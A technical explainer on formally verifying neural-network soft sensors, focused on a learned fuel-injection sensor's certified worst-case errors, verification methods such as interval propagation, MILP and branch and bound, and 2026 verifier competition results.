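If both inputs read 0.5, the first ReLU gives 0.1 and the second 0.05, so the estimate is 0.55. Suppose the true value is also 0.55, so the test error is zero. Suppose also that noise can shift each input by up to 0.1, to anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. This is far more noise than a good sensor has, but it simplifies the arithmetic. The estimate then ranges from 0.35 to 0.75, so a sensor with zero test error can still be wrong by 0.20, or 36% of the true value.

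### Robustness, output limits and monotonicity

Verifiers can prove several kinds of statement about a network, and engineers need to know which one they have.

A network is robust at a given reading x if small amounts of noise in x keep its estimate within a tolerance of the noise-free estimate, f(x). A network that always reads 20% low can therefore be perfectly robust, even though its worst-case error, which is measured against the true value, would be at least 20%. In *Verification of the learned model*, Grese and Pasareanu describe a variant called sensitivity, which perturbs only one input and finds the smallest change that alters a classifier's answer. The analysis can set different limits for upward and downward changes. For an engine, it would show which physical sensor has to be the most accurate. Terms vary between industries. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a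 talk from the aircraft-equipment maker Collins Aerospace, Cofer (2023) calls resistance to small disturbances "stability" and reserves "robustness" for inputs near the edge of the operating range.

Output limits apply to a whole region of the operating range and don't involve test points. For example, an engineer might require the estimated quantity to be between 15 and 30 mg whenever the fuel pressure and the injector opening time are within certain ranges.

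Monotonicity is a requirement on two readings. If the injector stays open longer in the second and nothing else changes, the estimated fuel quantity must not fall. The invented network has this property for x₂ because a higher x₂ raises the first ReLU, which the network adds, and lowers the second, which it subtracts. For x₁ the two effects oppose each other, so the estimate can rise or fall.

Collins Aerospace has tried all three on networks that estimate the remaining life of a mechanical bearing in an aircraft. Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, published the trained networks and properties so that others could test their tools on them. The 2026 edition of an annual contest for verification software still used them, and its report, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describes three networks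 with 60,000 to 262,000 parameters, which take 400 to 800 values from recent sensor readings. The robustness properties cover changes of 5% to 40% in 2 to 16 of these values. The monotonicity properties cover shifts of 5% to 20% in one direction. A further group of if-then rules requires the estimated remaining life to be in an expected range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges.

Ideally, robustness and monotonicity would hold over the whole operating range. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024) replaced each such global property with many local ones, each covering a small region around a point of the test data. They looked for proofs with a method that calculates with sets of readings, and for violations with simulations. They left to future work how much is lost by checking local properties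 instead of global ones, so the network could still violate a property between the regions. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a summary of the European aviation regulator's joint project with Collins, maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so the stakes in this application are modest.

### Searching for the worst reading

The quickest way to look for a large error is projected gradient descent, usually shortened to PGD. It is a search that runs as follows:

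1. Start at the measured reading or at a random point in the perturbation set.
2. Calculate the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each input on the error.
3. Move every input a small step in the direction that increases the error.
4. If an input has left the perturbation set, move it back to the edge.
5. Repeat from step 2, and keep the largest error found.

Wong and colleagues used ten steps, each a quarter of the permitted noise. The same proportion gives steps of 0.025 in the invented network. A search for the highest estimate starts at the measured reading, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.5. It first raises only x₂, because x₁ has no effect on the estimate while both ReLUs are on. After two steps the second ReLU switches off, and the search then raises both inputs. After two more steps it reaches x₁ = 0.55 and x₂ = 0.60, where the estimate is 0.75, the true maximum.

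The same search fails from a different starting point, x₁ = 0.40 and x₂ = 0.48. Both ReLUs are off there, so the estimate stays at 0.50 under any small change in the inputs. The gradient is zero and the search never moves. Developers therefore restart the search from many points, but no number of restarts shows that they have found the maximum. Any error the search finds is real, because it comes with a reading that causes it. The largest error found is therefore a lower limit on the worst case, but a safety argument needs an upper limit.

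The gap between the search result and the exact maximum varies greatly. It was small for the conventionally trained fuel sensor, where the search found a mean relative error of 43.9% and the exact maximum was 45.6%. The 2026 competition included a benchmark, SoundnessBench, whose designers had hidden violations from gradient searches. SuperSimple, a competing program that relies on PGD to find violations, found none of them, while the overall winner, which combines several methods, found 45.

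Random sampling gets worse at finding the largest error as the number of inputs grows. Sidrane, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Inverse Model Neural Networks*, studied a network that estimates the fuel in an aircraft's tank from nine pressure readings and three acceleration readings. They drew 63,000 random samples for each band of fuel mass, and the largest errors they found were well below the certified bound. To find out whether the bound was too pessimistic, they took the readings that the verifier had identified as worst and ran them through the original model. The resulting errors almost reached the bound, so most of the gap came from high-error readings that the samples had missed.

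### Interval propagation

The cheapest method that gives a certified bound replaces every number in the network with a range:

1. Each input lies between 0.4 and 0.6.
2. The sum x₁ + x₂ − 0.9 lies between 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1 and 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3. For x₁ − x₂ + 0.05, the smallest value combines the lowest x₁ with the highest x₂ and gives −0.15. The largest is 0.25.
3. After the ReLU, the first unit's output lies between 0 and 0.3 and the second's between 0 and 0.25.
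4. The estimate is at least 0.5 + 0 − 0.25 = 0.25 and at most 0.5 + 0.3 − 0 = 0.80.

The calculation takes about as long as evaluating the network twice. Its weakness is that step 4 treats the two units' ranges as independent, although both units depend on the same inputs. The first unit reaches 0.3 only if both inputs are 0.6, but the second unit then gives 0.05, not 0, so the estimate is 0.75. At the lower end, the second unit reaches 0.25 only at x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, where the first gives 0.1 and the estimate is 0.35. In a network with several layers, the loss of precision grows with each layer.

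Many tools therefore propagate shapes more detailed than boxes. One is the zonotope, a region with parallel opposite sides that represents how several quantities vary together. A star set adds linear constraints to such a description.

### Linear relaxation and its dual

Linear relaxation preserves how each unit depends on the inputs but loses some precision at the bend in the ReLU function. Let z be the weighted sum entering a ReLU unit, h the unit's output, and l and u the lower and upper limits on z from the interval calculation. If l is not negative, the unit is always on and h = z. If u is not positive, the unit is always off and h = 0. In both cases the unit behaves linearly, so the relaxation loses no precision there.

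A unit with l below zero and u above it is undecided. The relaxation allows h to take any value in the triangle between the ReLU curve and the straight line joining its end points:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u · (z − l) / (u − l)

Both units of the invented network are undecided, and their upper lines are h₁ ≤ 0.75·z₁ + 0.075 and h₂ ≤ 0.625·z₂ + 0.09375. All the conditions are now linear, so a standard linear-programming solver can find the highest and lowest estimates that satisfy them.

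The highest value is 0.7625, at x₁ = 0.55 and x₂ = 0.60. There the real unit would output 0.25, the same as z₁, but the triangle permits 0.2625. This excess of 0.0125 is the whole difference from the exact maximum. The lowest value is 0.3125, at x₁ = 0.50 and x₂ = 0.40, where the triangle permits the second unit to output 0.1875 instead of 0.15. The relaxation removes most of the interval method's error in the maximum and more than half of its error in the minimum.

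Solving a linear program for every reading is slow. The dual method obtains a valid limit from a formula. To find an upper limit on ŷ, it needs an upper limit on h₁, for which it takes the line above, and a lower limit on h₂. Since h₂ is at least 0 and at least z₂, it is also at least α·z₂ for every α between 0 and 1. Inserting both gives

ŷ ≤ −0.1 − 0.05·α + (0.75 − α)·x₁ + (0.75 + α)·x₂

The right-hand side is linear in the inputs, so it is largest when each input with a positive coefficient is 0.6 and each input with a negative coefficient is 0.4. The bound is 0.80 for both α = 0 and α = 1. For α = 0.75 it is 0.7625, the same as the linear program's answer. Every choice of α gives a correct bound, and a poor choice only makes it looser, so one can stop searching for a better α at any time and still have a proven bound.

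Deep networks have one such α for every undecided unit, and the program works backwards from the output to the inputs. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, improves the α values step by step with the same kind of gradient calculation used to train networks. Wong and colleagues used a dual method because it is fast enough to run during training, which let them minimise the bound itself.

### Mixed-integer programming

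An exact answer requires the bend itself. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) adds a variable a to each undecided unit that may only be 0 or 1. Sidrane and colleagues used these conditions:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

When a = 1, the second and fourth conditions force h = z, and when a = 0, the first and third force h = 0. Allowing a to take fractional values gives the triangle again. For example, at the point where the relaxation reached 0.7625, the first unit had a = 0.875.

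Two undecided units have four on-off patterns, and the estimate is a linear function of the inputs within each of them:

| First unit | Second unit | Estimate | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 2·x₂ − 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| On | Off | x₁ + x₂ − 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Off | On | 0.45 − x₁ + x₂ | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Off | Off | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The exact range is therefore 0.35 to 0.75. A good solver can rule out groups of patterns without checking each one. The result is exact for the network as a formula, ignoring rounding errors in the solver and the ECU.

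The method can also bound the error over the whole operating range if engineers can state the true value at every point. For the aircraft fuel gauge, Sidrane and colleagues had a physical model that computes the sensor readings from the fuel mass, the aircraft's attitude and the air pressure. They enclosed the model's curves between straight segments, put it into the same program as the network, and used the solver to find the largest difference between true and estimated mass. The network had three hidden layers of 64, 32 and 12 units. They divided the operating range into 7,488 cells, and the calculation took about an hour and a half on 148 processor cores, or 0.73 seconds per cell. The largest error was about 15% overall and 5% to 10% in most cells. The bound applies only to the 96.8% of possible cases in which every noise source stays within three standard deviations.

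### Branch and bound

Branch and bound combines the speed of relaxation with the exactness of case-splitting by splitting a problem only where the relaxation is too loose to give an answer.

Suppose an engineer wants proof that the invented network's estimate never exceeds 0.76. The relaxation gives an upper bound of 0.7625, which is too high to prove this. The program therefore picks an undecided unit, such as the first, and treats its two states separately. If the unit is off, the estimate cannot exceed 0.5. If it is on, h₁ equals z₁ exactly, so the triangle is no longer needed for that unit, and the relaxation gives an upper bound of 0.75. Both bounds are below 0.76, which completes the proof without splitting the second unit.

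The number of splits needed can depend on which unit the program splits first. If it had started with the second unit, the limit would have stayed at 0.7625 in the half where that unit is on, and the program would have needed another split. Much of the research on verifiers concerns good rules for choosing the unit. If the claim being checked is false, as it would be if it said that the estimate never exceeds 0.74, the program can eventually find a real reading that violates it.

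A program can also split the inputs. Cutting each input range of the invented network into eight parts gives 64 small boxes, and plain interval propagation over all of them gives bounds of 0.325 to 0.775. These bounds are still looser than those from one well-chosen split of a unit, but the method works for any kind of network. In a talk hosted by MathWorks, Collins Aerospace describes a similar approach for networks with few inputs. It divides the input range into ever smaller regions and proves that the network's error stays below a threshold in each one.

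For a true value of 0.55, the methods give these results:

| Method | Range of the estimate | Bound on the relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | 0.25 to 0.80 | 55% |
| Interval propagation in 64 boxes | 0.325 to 0.775 | 41% |
| Linear relaxation or best dual bound | 0.3125 to 0.7625 | 43% |
| MILP, or branch and bound run to the end | 0.35 to 0.75 | 36% |

### What makes verification expensive

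With k undecided units there are up to 2ᵏ on-off patterns. Ten undecided units give up to 1,024 patterns, and all 32 units of the fuel sensor would give up to about 4.3 billion. Small noise leaves most units decided. If the noise in the invented network were ±0.02 instead of ±0.1, both ReLUs would always be on, and linear relaxation would give the exact range of 0.51 to 0.59 without any splits. The amount of computation therefore grows with the size of both the perturbation set and the network.

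One of the competition's benchmarks isolates this effect by using existing networks rewritten to compute the same function with more undecided units. SuperSimple, which uses relaxation but never splits, solved 43% of these 120 tasks, while the two leading tools solved them all. Another benchmark translates 3-SAT logic puzzles into networks with a single hidden layer. Exact verification is thus at least as hard in general as 3-SAT, which has no known polynomial-time algorithm. Even a small network can be hard to verify for some choices of weights, although trained networks rarely resemble these translated puzzles.

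When the inputs are split, the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs, as the number of entries does in a lookup table. Dividing each input's range into eight parts gives 64 boxes for two inputs and about 10³⁶ for forty. Tools such as PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, therefore split the inputs for small problems and the ReLU units for larger networks.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

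The 2026 competition compared thirteen programs on rented cloud computers of equal cost. Each task consisted of a network, a property and a time limit, and a program had to prove the property or find a reading that violated it. Programs earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. Of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164, or 94%. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its two developers built it within two months using Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

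These benchmarks show the range of sizes:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit per task | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 (two tools) |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | about 90 s | 12 of 12 (three tools) |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 (three tools) |
| Bearing life | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | about 6 min on average | 62 of 62 (seven tools) |
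| Image classifier VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min on average | 18 of 18 (one tool) |

When researchers first published the collision-avoidance tasks, some took days and others never finished. The seven tools proved that the bearing-life network has 45 of the properties its designers wrote down and lacks 17. These methods scale well enough for the properties in this benchmark, though EASA's summary of the 2023 project still lists their scalability as a challenge.

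A network's number of parameters does not reliably predict how difficult a task is. VGG-16 is very large, but some of its tasks change only one pixel. On far smaller image classifiers trained for robustness, the best tool solved only 38 of 60 tasks, which were deliberately chosen to include hard cases. In a broader trial of the same classifiers, α,β-CROWN failed to finish 5% of 60,000 tasks within 1,000 seconds each.

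Eight of the thirteen programs gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. Agate had 955 such answers, partly because of a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one, while Vibecheck, PyRAT and three others had none. The totals do not separate false proofs from faulty counterexamples. This matters to a safety engineer because running the network once exposes a faulty counterexample, whereas a false proof looks just like a correct one. Some tools also report results that fall short of proof. The developer of SobolBox describes its positive results as "high-confidence but unsound" because they rest on sampling. Running two independently written verifiers is a sensible precaution. Ladner and colleagues list proofs that a separate program can check as a long-term goal for these tools.

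The sentence classifier is the closest match to an engine sensor. It has one hidden layer of 128 ReLU units, four times as many as the fuel sensor. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved 418 of its properties and refuted the other 662. SuperSimple's gradient search also found all 662 violations, but its relaxation, without splitting, proved only 161 of the 418 true properties. Small networks therefore still need branch and bound or MILP. Using a small network also doesn't protect against faulty tools, since 86 of NeuralSAT's 94 marked answers and 54 of nnenum's 58 came from this benchmark.

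Finding the exact worst case around one reading is now routine for a network of engine-control size. Wong and colleagues' MILP solver took about a second per test point, or 15 to 20 minutes for all 1,000. Covering the whole operating range is harder because almost every unit is then undecided. The controller certificates in the table must hold for every possible state, so they show that it can be done for networks with a few thousand parameters and up to six inputs. Cofer also considers high-criticality uses most promising for networks with a small number of numerical inputs, each with a known minimum and maximum. A fuel sensor that takes a long time series does not fit this description, even if its network is tiny.

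Engineers cannot bound the error over the whole range without a formula for the true value. They can still prove output limits and monotonicity across that range, and they can bound the error around measured points. Verification work covers recurrent networks, such as the LSTM sensors from Mazda and Mercedes-Benz, less well. Several verifiers accept them, and *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis* (2023) extends star sets to time series of varying length, but none of the networks described in the 2026 competition report is recurrent.

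## What has been proved about a fuel-injection sensor?

Wong and colleagues computed the largest error that sensor noise could cause at each of 1,000 test points of a learned fuel-injection sensor. For a conventionally trained network, these worst-case errors averaged 45.6% of the true fuel quantity. Robust training, which minimises a certified bound on the error, reduced the average to 16.5% but raised the error on undisturbed readings from 6.6% to 10.8%. The proofs cover only noise up to a fixed size around the 1,000 test points.

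### Four networks for one sensor

The learned sensor estimates how much fuel the injector delivers during a short interval. It uses a series of readings from one physical sensor over that interval and a single reading from another, whose value hardly changes in that time. Wong and colleagues, a team from Bosch and Carnegie Mellon University, do not say what the two physical sensors measure. They rescaled all the inputs to run from 0 to 1 and expressed the fuel quantity as a fraction of its maximum.

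The study compared four ways of training the same small network. The standard way minimised the ordinary squared error, and the second did the same on readings with random noise added. The other two minimised a certified bound, one for all fuel quantities and one mainly for large quantities. The assumed noise was up to 1% for each reading in the series and 0.1% for the single reading.

The table gives the mean relative error over the 1,000 test points. The random-noise column averages the error over 1,000 noise draws from each perturbation set. Projected gradient descent found the searched noise, mixed-integer programming computed the exact worst case, and the faster dual method produced the values in the last column.

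| Training | No added noise | Random noise | Searched noise | Exact worst case | Dual bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.61% | 8.76% | 43.88% | 45.63% | 50.09% |
| Noisy data | 6.79% | 7.86% | 33.38% | 35.07% | 40.29% |
| Robust | 10.78% | 10.89% | 16.40% | 16.51% | 16.84% |
| Targeted robust | 6.53% | 8.21% | 34.26% | 35.55% | 38.78% |

Random noise adds about 2 percentage points to the standard network's error, while the worst noise of the same size adds 39. In one plotted example, the search found a curve that stayed within normal sensor noise but raised the error from 4% to 15%.

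### Why random errors cancel and aligned errors add up

A linear sensor is enough to explain this difference. Suppose the estimate is

ŷ = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ + … + w_n·x_n + c

and each reading x_i is off by d_i, which can be anything between −ε and +ε. The estimate then shifts by w₁·d₁ + … + w_n·d_n. The shift is largest when every d_i has its full size and the same sign as its weight:

largest shift = ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_n|)

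Current training methods use the same rule to pass ranges through a layer. For instance, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) multiplies the half-width of each input range by the absolute value of the weight.

If the errors are independent and equally likely to take any value in their range, most of them cancel. The standard deviation of the shift is then

typical shift = ε · √((w₁² + w₂² + … + w_n²) / 3)

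Suppose an invented sensor has 40 readings, weights of +0.3 or −0.3, and ε = 0.01. The largest shift is 40 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.12, and the typical shift is 0.011. At a true fuel quantity of 0.5, these are errors of 24% and 2.2%. Fewer than one random draw in ten million would produce a shift at least half as big as the largest. For n weights of equal size, the largest shift is √(3n) times the typical one, so the ratio grows with the number of readings.

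A ReLU network is exactly linear as long as no hidden unit switches on or off, and the published results fit the linear model well. In that model, the worst noise shifts the estimate by a fixed amount, so the relative error should be largest where there is little fuel, and the results show that it is. For the standard network, multiplying the extra relative error in each fifth of the fuel range by the quantity at the middle of that fifth always gives between 0.11 and 0.12 of full scale.

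*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (Zhang and Frank, 2026) proves a related result for models that average their estimates over random noise. It limits the overall length of the disturbance instead of the size of each error. In its bound, the most harmful disturbance changes each input in proportion to that input's effect on the estimate.

The linear model also explains why training on noisy data helped so little against the worst noise. If the invented sensor has no other error, random noise adds 0.011² ≈ 0.00012 to its average squared error, while the worst noise adds 0.12² = 0.0144, about 120 times as much. Training on random noise alone therefore does little to reduce the weights. In the experiment, the network trained on noisy data had the best result of the four against random noise, at 7.86%, but its exact worst case was still 35.07%.

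### Training on the bound

Robust training makes the worst noise part of the training objective. The exact solver is too slow for a program that has to process 20,000 examples many times over, so Wong and colleagues used the limits ℓ and u from the dual method. Within these limits, the estimate is furthest from the true value y at one end:

largest squared error ≤ max((ℓ − y)², (u − y)²)

They call the average of the right-hand side over the training examples the robust mean squared error. Training then takes four steps:

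1. Take a batch of 512 examples.
2. Compute ℓ and u for each one with the dual formula.
3. Take the larger of the two squared distances from the true value and average it over the batch.
4. Calculate how each weight affects this average, and adjust all the weights slightly to reduce it.

The program repeated this for 1,000 passes through the data.

If m is the midpoint of the interval and r is half its width, the loss for one example equals (|m − y| + r)². Training can reduce it by moving the interval towards the true value y or by narrowing the interval. The invented network used earlier to compare verification methods had a true value of 0.55 and a best dual range of 0.3125 to 0.7625. Its ordinary loss was zero, but its robust loss was (0.0125 + 0.225)² ≈ 0.056, nearly all of it due to the interval's width.

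Robust training mainly narrowed the fuel sensor's intervals. It cut the error added by the worst noise from 39 percentage points (a shift of about 0.12 of full scale) to less than 6 (about 0.02).

The dual bound is also much tighter for the robust network, exceeding the exact worst case by only 0.3 points, compared with 4.5 points for the standard one. *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2024) gives a general reason: most verification methods lose more precision as the sets they calculate with grow. Training a network to have small output sets therefore makes it easier to verify as well as more robust. For the robust fuel sensor, a developer could use the dual bound instead of the exact solver with little loss of precision.

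### What robustness costs

The robust network's error on undisturbed readings is 4 percentage points higher than the standard network's. The increase is proportionally greatest for large injections, where the error more than doubles. Each cell in the next table gives the mean error without added noise, followed by the mean exact worst-case error. The fuel quantity runs from 0 to 1.

| Training | Below 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.8 and above |
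|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16.0% / 125.4% | 8.2% / 48.4% | 4.5% / 28.9% | 2.9% / 19.8% | 2.5% / 15.1% |
| Noisy data | 15.6% / 91.1% | 8.6% / 37.4% | 5.0% / 24.0% | 2.9% / 16.5% | 2.6% / 12.9% |
| Robust | 19.8% / 34.5% | 11.5% / 17.1% | 9.5% / 13.5% | 7.3% / 10.4% | 6.8% / 9.1% |
| Targeted robust | 14.3% / 107.5% | 7.3% / 37.2% | 5.7% / 20.9% | 3.2% / 12.0% | 2.8% / 9.0% |

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable because a network cannot distinguish noise from a real change of the same size. Suppose two injections differ by 0.1 in fuel quantity, but their readings are so similar that noise could make them identical. The network would then give the same estimate for both, and that estimate would be wrong by at least 0.05 for one of them. Only better or additional physical sensors could remove this loss.

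Another part may come from the training method. Koller and colleagues note that loose bounds can restrict a network more than robustness requires. This could have happened here even though the finished fuel sensor has tight bounds, because training may have avoided more accurate networks with loose bounds.

Whether robust training is worthwhile depends on the noise. Under random noise, the robust network's mean error is 10.89%, against 8.76% for the standard network and 7.86% for the one trained on noisy data. If the errors in a real engine are independent, robust training makes the sensor less accurate on average, and adding noise to the training data is the better remedy. The robust network would have the lower average error only if more than about 7% of readings had the worst possible noise and the rest had random noise. If a single large error is dangerous, an engineer may still prefer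 the robust network when that share is much smaller.

### Targeting the large injections

Targeted training tries to avoid the loss of accuracy by demanding robustness only where it matters most. According to Wong and colleagues, accuracy typically matters more for quantities between 0.6 and 1.0 than for smaller ones. A network trained only on large injections would generalise less well, so they kept all the data and mixed two losses:

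targeted loss = λ · (squared error on all data) + (1 − λ) · (robust squared error on the upper range)

For large injections, targeted training gives most of the protection of fully robust training with almost no loss of accuracy. With λ = 0.8, the network's error in the upper range was 3% without noise, close to the standard network's 2.7%, and its average worst-case error fell from 17.78% to 10.69%. The fully robust network's worst-case error was slightly lower, at about 9.8%, but its error without noise was about 7%.

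The worst-case error is still large for small injections. Below 0.2, it averages 107%, or roughly 0.11 of full scale. If the sensor underestimates by that much, a controller aiming for a quantity of 0.10 would inject about 0.21, about twice as much as it should. An engine at idle or light load needs only small injections, so developers should choose the target range based on how the control unit uses the estimate under those conditions.

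Training to minimise squared error also favours large injections, because a given deviation counts the same at every fuel quantity even though it is a larger relative error in a small injection. A network trained to minimise relative error might be more accurate for small injections and less accurate for large ones, but the team did not report one.

### An average of worst cases

The study's summary gives 16.5% as a mean relative error, but gives the targeted sensor's relative error in the upper range as at most 10.69%. The 10.69% is also a mean, taken over all test points from 0.6 to 1.0, as is the 17.78% for the standard network. It could easily be misread as a limit for every reading, but the average worst case between 0.6 and 0.8 is 11.97%, so at least one reading in that range must exceed 10.69%.

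The robust network's average of 16.51% does not limit the error of individual readings either. Almost a third of the test points could have a worst-case error of 50% without raising the average above that figure. In the lowest fifth of the fuel range the average is 34.5%, so at least one reading there can be wrong by at least that much.

Small injections also strongly affect the overall averages. The figures for the five ranges reproduce the overall results if about 17% of the test points lie below 0.2, in which case these points account for nearly half of the standard network's 45.63%. The same network would have had a considerably different overall figure on a test set with a different mix of large and small injections.

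Wong and colleagues used an exact solver to find the worst case for each test point, but they published only the averages. Engineers deciding whether to accept such a sensor would also need the largest of these values and the share of points that exceed the permitted error. Their scatter plots mark the permitted error with lines, and some large injections fall outside those lines even without added noise.

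The team also does not state how many injectors or engines supplied the data, or which temperatures and fuels the data covered, so it is unclear how far the result generalises. It reports one network for each training method and no variation between repeated training runs, so small differences, such as 6.53% versus 6.61%, may be due to chance.

### Between the test points

Even a published maximum would cover only the perturbation sets around the 1,000 test points. Each set is a box at most 2% of the scale wide in any direction. With two inputs, 1,000 such boxes could cover at most 40% of all possible readings. With three, the limit falls to 0.8%, and with a long time series to practically nothing. Real injector readings vary far less than this calculation assumes, since the curves of successive injections resemble one another. But nobody has shown that the boxes cover the readings that occur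 in use.

Studies of power grids suggest that the gaps matter. Grid operators solve a set of equations to find the cheapest safe output of their generators, and a neural network can approximate the solution much faster. In *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020), Venzke, Qu and colleagues computed the worst cases of such networks over the whole range of possible electricity demand. Some were ten times as large as those found by conventional methods. The worst cases occurred at the edges of the training data's range, and training on a wider range than the network would later need reduced them. Developers of a fuel sensor could do the same by recording injections slightly beyond the engine's normal limits.

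A worst case can also lie between two tested conditions. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) verifies small networks that steer a simulated car from camera images. The researchers blended a clear image with a foggy one and computed the steering error for every strength of fog in between. On a scale where 1 is the largest tolerable steering error, one network reached 0.69 in full fog but 1.01 at 41% of full strength. With a low sun, the error was 0.37 at full strength and 1.87 at 60%. Checking only the end points would have passed the network in both conditions, although the car left its lane in each. The error in fog exceeds the limit by only 0.01, and the researchers have not yet driven the car at the intermediate strengths.

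A network's error can be bounded over a whole range of inputs only by comparing the network with a known function. *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (2022) does this, but there is no such function for the fuel sensor.

Engineers could partly close this gap by showing that the true fuel quantity anywhere inside the box around a test point differs from the quantity measured at that point by at most D. The error at a new reading inside the box would then be at most the test point's certified bound plus D. Covering the whole operating range would also require test points dense enough for every reading to fall inside some box. The fuel study provides neither such test points nor a physical argument for D.

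### Could the worst noise occur in an engine?

Wong and colleagues concede that a fuel sensor may never encounter the worst possible noise, since nobody is choosing the errors to do harm. They use the worst case so that the specification holds for every pattern of noise within the limits. The specification could still lead engineers to reject a good sensor.

The steering experiment includes such a case. Ghalan and colleagues trained another network on clear, foggy, night-time and low-sun images, and on one of the two roads their method did not certify it for fog or for night. The simulated car still stayed in its lane in both conditions. No constant strength of fog or darkness pushed the steering error over the limit. That happened only if the strength changed from one position to the next, at 133 positions along the road, always in the direction that made the error worse, and real fog does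 not change in this way.

For the fuel sensor, however, complete independence is just as unrealistic. The readings in the time series all come from one physical sensor within a short interval, so they share its wiring, power supply and calibration. If the sensor reads 0.8% of full scale too high, every reading shifts by that amount. Electrical interference that occurs at every injection would distort the same part of the curve each time. Such errors do not cancel out over many combustions.

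The effect of a shared offset depends on the signs of the weights. In the invented linear sensor, an offset of 0.01 in every reading has no effect if half the weights are +0.3 and half are −0.3, but it shifts the estimate by the full 0.12 if all of them are +0.3. The certified bound covers every pattern of errors within the 1% limit, so developers do not need to know how the errors are correlated.

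The bound covers only errors up to 1%, and ageing and faults can easily cause larger ones. In the linear model, the shift grows in proportion to the noise, so an error of 2% per reading would add roughly 78 percentage points to the standard network's average worst case and 11 to the robust network's. These figures are only estimates, because more hidden units may switch on or off with the larger error. Broken sensors can produce far larger errors. Xue, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Research on Anomaly Data Preprocessing Technology for Deep Learning Soft Sensor Models*, warn that faulty and missing readings can severely degrade a learned sensor, and that several such problems can occur together in industry. *A zero-shot soft sensor modeling approach using adversarial learning* also treats faults in the physical sensors as a weakness of existing learned sensors.

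A more realistic perturbation set could combine small independent noise with a larger shared offset. The steering study's method suits the offset because it describes a family of disturbances with a single number. A developer could define drift as a shared offset of −5% to +5% on all readings and have a verifier compute the worst error over that range. This would allow for larger faults without including thousands of patterns that no real sensor produces.

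### Attacks on other industrial sensors

Research on other industrial sensors confirms that the sensitivity is not limited to Bosch's data. Most of this research is about intruders who deliberately alter the readings. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural-Network-Based Soft Sensors* (Kong and Ge, 2022) studies such attacks and includes experiments on ammonia synthesis. In that process, a false estimate could lead operators to reduce the feed or lower the reaction temperature unnecessarily, according to *Adversarial Robustness Enhancement for Deep Learning-Based Soft Sensors* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2024).

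Guo and colleagues attacked a sensor that estimates a quality measure for silicon crystals from eight readings, such as heater power and crystal diameter. Their attacker did not know the sensor's network, so it trained a substitute network to find harmful disturbances. This attack raised the mean error from 0.0012 to 0.0031. An older attack, which changes the estimate more noticeably, raised it to 0.0114.

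The usual defence is adversarial training, which adds the disturbed readings found by such a search to the training data. It reduced the error under attack from 0.0031 to 0.0017, but raised the error on normal readings from 0.0012 to 0.0034, which is higher than the original network's error under attack. The researchers' improved version, which trains the network to process normal and disturbed readings alike, avoided this loss of accuracy, with errors of 0.0010 on normal readings and 0.0011 under attack. But it barely helped against one other attack, where the error was 0.0031 with the defence and 0.0032 without it. A certified bound avoids this problem because it covers every disturbance within its limits, regardless of how an attacker finds it.

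More recently, *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-based Soft Sensors* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) added a detector to protect a sensor that estimates how far a rotor deforms when it heats up. The detector was at least 98.4% accurate at identifying readings with large disturbances. Readings with small disturbances are harder to identify, so they go to a network trained to tolerate such disturbances. Across four kinds of attack, this training cut the mean error from 0.038–0.045 to 0.014–0.028. The evidence again comes from trying known attacks and doesn't prove that the sensor withstands others.

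The mathematics of two further studies is closer to that of the fuel sensor. *An Adversarial Attacker for Neural Networks in Regression Problems* computed harmful disturbances from how sensitive the output is to each input, as the linear model suggests, and found them more effective than random ones on real industrial data. In *A Novel Adversarial Attack Method for Time-Series Regression Models*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) attacked models that estimate quantities from time series in simulated copies of industrial equipment.

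### Certified training since 2020

Since the fuel study, researchers have developed several new methods of certified training, mostly for classifiers. Many use interval propagation, which is very fast but gives looser bounds than the dual method. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) lists three methods, SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP, that reduce the resulting loss of accuracy by using smaller boxes or combining the bounds with disturbances found by search. It also cites evidence that tighter bounds do not necessarily produce better networks, so the dual method may not have been the best choice for training the fuel sensor.

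Koller and colleagues represent the possible outputs as a zonotope, which is tighter than a box, and train the network to make that set small and well placed. They want a network that a fast verifier can check without splitting the problem into cases.

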